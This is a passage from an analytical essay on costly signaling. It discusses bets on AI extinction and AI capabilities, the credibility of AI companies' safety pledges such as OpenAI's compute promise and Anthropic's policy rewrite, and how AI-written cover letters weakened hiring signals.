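People sometimes use the loose sense of the word to dismiss effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, or people who warn about the dangers of AI. Suppose 100 people warn about AI and 90 of them do it to look clever or caring. Their motives don't change the danger, but they do change how much the number of warnings should persuade anyone. If the 90 would have said the same thing whether or not the danger was real, their warnings are not evidence for or against it, and a listener still has to examine the arguments. The same is true of people who dismiss the danger to look sensible.

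In Spence's sense of "signaling," the accusation would be a kind of compliment. Giving up a well-paid job over AI risk would be too expensive for a researcher who didn't care about it. Doing so is therefore good evidence of concern, although a sincere person can be wrong. Grace also points out that the theory doesn't imply that signaling is bad.

### What a bet reveals

Hanson's best-known remedy for insincere claims is betting. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), he complained that universities reward researchers for being popular and eloquent more than for being right. He proposed markets where anyone could bet on scientific questions, and the odds would be a public record of expert opinion.

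Hanson's example was Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died in 1930, when most geologists still thought it impossible. Wegener could have offered a small bet at 1-4 odds, implying at least a 20% chance that he was right. His critics would then have had to accept that estimate or bet against him, rather than just ridicule him.

The arithmetic is simple. Someone who risks s to win w on a claim, and believes it with probability p, expects to win pw and lose (1 - p)s. The bet is worth making if

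p > s/(s + w).

Risking $1 to win $4 is profitable on average only if the chance of winning is above 20%, and risking $900 to win $100 requires a chance above 90%. On the $900 bet, someone who is 95% sure expects to gain $50, while someone who is only 60% sure but pretends to be certain expects to lose $300. A bet is a tied-hands signal because the bettor pays only if the claim proves wrong. Sincere bettors expect to profit from this honest signal, so it cannot be credible because of any expense to them.

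A single bet shows what someone believes, but a record of many bets can also help show whether those beliefs are accurate. Hanson described Piers Corbyn, an astrophysicist with an unusual theory of the weather, who bet against a bookmaker that used the official forecasters' odds. Corbyn won 80% of about 25 bets a month for six months. Hanson put the probability of doing this by luck somewhere between 1 in 200 and 1 in 10^20, depending on how independent the bets were, so even a long record can be hard to interpret.

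Caplan goes further in Econlib's *Bets beat the market epistemically*. He argues that people who refuse to bet at all show they know, deep down, that they don't know what they are talking about. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who, according to Caplan, thinks bets have no such value and asks why good bettors don't own successful hedge funds.

Caplan infers too much from a refusal to bet, because betting sends other messages as well. Hanson, himself an advocate of bets, suggested in *Why Do Bets Look Bad?* that offering one can make someone look confrontational, impulsive, greedy or too earnest for casual conversation. Another Econlib writer says small bets aren't worth the aggravation, because winning $50 wouldn't change his life and losing would make him feel bad.

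The formula also assumes that a dollar is worth the same whether the bettor wins or loses. In an online discussion titled *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, one participant recalled considering a bet that his employer's shares would fall, as insurance in case the company went bankrupt. Suppose an employee thinks her company has a 10% chance of failing and can risk $100 to win $400 if it does. By the formula, she should bet only if the chance is above 20%. But if money would be worth three times as much to her after losing her job, her expected benefit is equivalent to $120 and her expected loss is $90, so she takes the bet.

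### Betting on the end of the world

Bets on human extinction are the extreme case, because anyone who correctly bets on it won't be alive to use the winnings. Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI researcher who fears that AI will kill everyone, solved this problem in 2017 by having Caplan, the skeptic, pay first. Caplan explains in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and that Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humans are still living on the Earth's surface on January 1, 2030.

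If Yudkowsky valued money now and money in 2030 equally, taking the bet would imply that he put the chance of extinction above 50%. But the bet is also a loan, and Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed at 2% above inflation, he would have owed only about $129 in 2030, and extinction would have canceled that debt too. The ordinary loan would have been better for him however likely he thought extinction was. Caplan's acceptance of the bet is also weak evidence of his beliefs, because if he would otherwise have saved the $100 at 2%, the bet leaves him better off in every future he survives.

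The bet is still open, and Caplan has since made a second one. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he reports paying Greg Colbourn $250, which Colbourn must repay as $500, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survives to the same date. That is a real interest rate of more than 18% a year. Caplan also asks why people who expect AI to kill everyone don't borrow heavily and enjoy their last years. This is a reasonable challenge to people who are nearly certain, but someone who puts the risk at 20% would still have an 80% chance of surviving with the debt.

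Colbourn had already made a larger bet, which his opponent, Vasco Grilo, describes in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027*. In 2024 Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn must pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn thought money would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than later. If he valued one euro in 2024 as much as three in 2027, he would have gained from the bet even if he were certain that humanity would survive.

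He also wanted publicity. When commenters told him that a loan would be cheaper, Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income, and that he mainly wanted to show how serious he was. A large bet attracts attention, but one commenter objected that people who accept bad odds for publicity make bets less useful as evidence of belief. For example, if a bettor values the attention at $5,000, a bluff with an expected loss of $3,000 is worth making.

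The loser might also not pay. Colbourn offered his house as security, but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Grilo calculated that he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised sum to do better than investing the money, and decided he trusted Colbourn enough.

### Betting on what AI can do

Bets on AI's abilities avoid some of these problems because they can be settled while both sides are still around to pay. On December 30, 2024, the AI skeptic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, announced one in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel both men accept. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery. The loser gives money to a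 charity the winner chooses, $20,000 if Brundage loses and $2,000 if Marcus does.

By the formula, Brundage should accept only if he puts his chance of winning above 91%. Marcus needs only a 9% chance, so he could reasonably accept whether he seriously doubts he will win or is nearly certain of it, and the announcement includes a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds. *2025 in AI predictions* records a separate, more informative forecast from Marcus that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

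The stakes are also smaller than they look. Both men promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the bet determines only who chooses the charities. If Brundage thought Marcus's charity did 90% as much good as his own choice, losing would cost him the equivalent of $2,000, not $20,000. He would still need the same chance of winning to break even, but he would lose much less if he were overconfident.

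The bet has a year left. In early January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but AI has had nearly two years of progress since then.

After mocking what he saw as inflated predictions about AI in March 2025, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet that AI would not produce a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had conceded.

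## AI companies' safety pledges and AI-written job applications, 2022 to 2026

AI companies usually decide for themselves what their safety promises require and whether they have kept them, unlike bettors, who set a stake and a deadline and, if they are careful, agree on a judge. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and technology, asked how companies and governments could make such promises believable.

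CSET borrowed its four kinds of cost from Quek, who sorted signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. The examples in the table are CSET's.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | None | Building facilities to test AI systems |
| Tied hands | Later | Avoids the cost | Public commitments to test models |
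| Installment | Later | None | Long-term tracking of the chips in data centers |
| Reducible | At once | Recovers some of the cost | Investing in models that people can interpret |

Some installment costs are inescapable, for instance when closing a military base would cost more than running it. The sender can stop paying other installment costs, so Quek argues that a promise to pay them may need to be backed by a separate penalty. He compares reducible costs to packing one's bags before threatening to move out, because the packing is wasted only if the person stays. Similarly, a company that invests in understanding its models gets more value from that investment if it later carries out the safety checks it promised.

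CSET's summary defines a costly signal as one whose sender suffers a loss for backing down. This definition fits tied-hands signals, but senders bear sunk and installment costs even if they keep their word.

### The report and the OpenAI board

OpenAI published a long account of the risks of its GPT-4 model in March 2023, but CSET judged that the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it by setting off a rush among competitors. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similar product. CSET counted the business Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and read the delay as a sign that the company was willing to avoid "frantic corner-cutting."

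The delay is weaker evidence than this suggests. A company that cared less about safety would have lost the same business by waiting, so the delay could distinguish it from a company that cared more only if they valued safety differently, as with governments that spend the same amount to mobilize. A company whose product wasn't ready would have waited too. Outsiders also learned Anthropic's reasons mainly from Anthropic.

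Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the paper came out in October 2023. According to a New York Times account summarized by Futurism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reprimanded her by email, saying the paper put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. The board fired Altman that November, but he returned within days and Toner left. She later alleged, as Fortune (2024) reported, that Altman had lied to other directors to get her removed over the paper. She described this as the last of many such incidents.

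OpenAI's new board rejected her criticisms, citing an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*, the review found that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not led to Altman's firing. That finding doesn't settle whether he misled anyone, and OpenAI has not published the full review.

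The Times also quoted Altman as writing that any criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. This fits signaling theory, because a director who criticizes her own company risks her seat, while an outside critic has much less to lose.

### Three pledges

A safety pledge is usually a tied-hands signal. Suppose a company would gain G by breaking its promise, outsiders would find out with probability d, and exposure would cost the company P. The threat of exposure deters it only if

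d × P > G.

If breaking the promise would save $200 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, exposure has to cost more than $2 billion.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Only insiders could check this, because OpenAI published neither the total nor the team's share. Insiders also had a reason to keep quiet. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they did not promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI then dropped the policy.

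The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the pledged 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests. The pledge was an installment cost, and little but bad publicity deterred OpenAI from ceasing to meet it.

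Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. These commitments were easier to check in one respect, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and anyone could see whether it had. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies that had published frameworks.

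The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Outsiders can rarely check whether they keep this promise, because each company sets its own thresholds and runs most of the tests. Breaking the commitments also carries no legal penalty. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the usual safety document only some weeks later. Outsiders noticed the delay quickly, but the main penalty was an open letter in which sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied the accusation.

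Anthropic made a more demanding pledge in September 2023, promising to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. It rewrote this policy in February 2026. Axios reported that Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It added that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, that governments had been slow to act, and that a company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone. In June, it wrote that without global coordination, companies would have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive pressure (quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI and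 Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*).

This may be a good argument against pausing unilaterally, but competitors were an obvious problem in 2023 too. The original pledge was credible only if Anthropic would rather fall behind than break it, and nothing prevented the company from changing the terms before they became too burdensome. The new promise is easier to believe because keeping it requires less sacrifice, but Anthropic still judges for itself whether it has a lead.

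Anthropic announced the change openly, so outsiders did not have to detect it. Soon afterward, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, critics took it as proof that even the most cautious companies will sacrifice safety when competition increases. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement criticizing Anthropic. The Next Web reported that month, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, that the signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, and the organizers also cited the February decision. The center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by November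 24. Such criticism hurts Anthropic's reputation, but Anthropic argued that stopping while its rivals continued would have been worse.

Anthropic has also held back a product since dropping the pledge. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes how the company limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. This meant giving up some sales, which is better evidence of caution than a promise. But the restriction also advertised how capable the model was, so a less cautious company might have found it worthwhile too.

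*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses whether the United States could reassure other countries that it wouldn't use advanced AI to destroy them. It gives two reasons why a promise that is credible today may not stay credible, and both plausibly apply to companies too. A penalty that looks large now may look trivial once AI has made the sender much richer or more powerful. The people in charge may also change, or change their minds. Patell and Guest therefore consider actions that would make the promise difficult or impossible to break, though many of their examples depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

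In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs able to read each other's code can make verifiable commitments, such as cooperating only if the other program is identical. A company cannot publish its future decisions in a form that rivals could check this way.

### What happened to the cover letter

With job applications, the problem is not that the sender may back out later. AI has changed what the signal costs to send.

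Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on the freelancing site Freelancer.com between 2021 and 2024. They used a language model to score how well each application was tailored to the job posting. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, scoring one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding about $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. In applications sent after late March 2024, the same increase in score was worth about $15.

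To send the original signal, applicants spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the posting and writing their application, but they had to do this many times. In another sample from the same site, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that only about one application in 190 led to an offer. At that rate, an extra minute on each application adds about three hours of work per offer, which may be enough to deter someone who is unlikely to do the job well.

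Before language models, applicants who spent more time on their letters tailored them more closely and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers could therefore use the letters to help predict the quality of the work. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that wrote applications automatically. Letters written with it scored more than twice the old average for tailoring, and those that took applicants longer tended to score lower. Time spent still predicted good work, but tailoring had become a poor indicator of how much time an applicant had spent.

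These findings come from records of what applicants and employers did, but Galdin and Silbert used a simulation to estimate the effect on who gets hired. They modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, inferred workers' abilities from their bids and effort, and then removed written signals completely. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to need higher pay, which put them at a disadvantage when employers had little besides price to judge them by. Employers were about as well off as before, because wages fell by 5%.

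The simulated change is more extreme than what had happened. In 2024, tailoring still had more than half its earlier value to applicants. The workers' abilities are also estimates that depend on the model, since nobody tested the workers.

Cui and colleagues studied 5 million letters for programming and internet marketing jobs in the months around the tool's launch. They measured tailoring more simply, by how many keywords a letter shared with the posting. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks, when an employer contacts an applicant to talk privately, fell by 51%, and the link between tailoring and job offers fell by 79%. Applicants had used the tool for only 17% of letters, but an employer who can't tell which ones has a reason to discount every letter, including those that people wrote themselves.

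Access to the tool seems to have brought applicants more callbacks at first, but the advantage faded after about two months. Meanwhile, the link between callbacks and an applicant's review score, which summarizes past jobs on the site, rose by about 5%, but the link between offers and the score didn't change. Employers may have relied a little more on work histories, or they may just have read less of the list, since the score also determines the order in which they see applicants.

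A good review record is harder to fake than a cover letter because a weak worker would have to satisfy a series of clients to get one. But even able newcomers have no record. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled, but this doesn't show whether the right people were hired.

Evidence from ordinary jobs is thinner. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues recruited 137 students at two Dutch universities to write cover letters for entry-level jobs at four large companies, including Philips and PwC. They gave some of the students ChatGPT and blocked it for the others. The companies' recruiters, who didn't know about the experiment, rated the letters from the ChatGPT group higher, and weaker applicants improved the most. But the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview applicants from that group. ChatGPT had improved the introductions and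 conclusions, while recruiters cared mainly about clarity and the applicant's motivation.

That result may be out of date, because the students used ChatGPT 3.5 in spring 2024. Niccolò Zaccaria, one of the researchers, says in SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* that the study probably underestimates the influence of newer tools.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters read some of the same letters. They could not tell better than chance which applicants had used ChatGPT. When the researchers told them which ones had, the recruiters rated the best unassisted letters more highly and were more likely to invite those applicants to an interview.

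### Why easier writing can take more effort

In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) shows that a tool that makes writing easier can create more work for able applicants. In his model, AI saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones, so the stronger ones have to produce more to stand out.

Spence's numbers illustrate this, if the price of the AI is ignored. An applicant gains 1 if an employer believes she is able, and each unit of tailoring costs a weaker applicant 1 and an abler one 0.5. The abler applicant needs just over one unit to stand out, at a cost of about 0.5. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a unit to 0.25 for the weaker applicant and 0.2 for the abler one. The weaker applicant would now produce up to four units to gain 1. The abler applicant therefore needs slightly more than four, at a total cost of about 0.8, which is 60% more than before even though each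 unit costs her less than half as much.

The abler applicant's total cost is the gain from standing out multiplied by the ratio of her cost per unit of tailoring to the weaker applicant's. AI raised that ratio from 0.5 to 0.8. If it had halved both applicants' costs, the ratio would have stayed the same, and she would have done twice as much tailoring for the same total cost. If the ratio reached 1, no amount of tailoring would distinguish her. Vaccari finds that even at lower ratios, both kinds of applicant may send the same letter if standing out would cost the abler one more than she would gain.

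A supervised work trial avoids this problem if AI can't do the work. Suppose an hour of trial takes 1 unit of effort from the weaker applicant and 0.3 from the abler one. A trial of just over an hour is enough to identify the abler applicant and takes about 0.3 units of her effort. If the employer can supervise only half an hour, the abler applicant must add two units of tailoring, which brings her total effort to about 0.55. In Vaccari's model, able applicants who separate themselves with the least effort use the trial first and add written work only if the trial is too short.

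Vaccari assumes that able people have a bigger advantage in a trial than on paper, which is reasonable as long as supervisors can keep AI out of the trial. But more testing doesn't always help. In one version of the model, a higher minimum amount of testing leads an AI company with no competitors to switch from serving abler applicants to serving weaker ones, and employers end up with less information.

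By the same reasoning, a degree should remain a useful signal if students earn it through supervised exams and practical work, but less so if they earn it through essays written at home, regardless of how much extra pay graduates now get for completing a degree. Proof of personhood, a way to show online that an account belongs to a distinct human being, also has to depend on something AI can't easily produce in bulk, such as a credential that each person can obtain only once and in person. The owner could still lend the credential to someone else or let AI write the messages.
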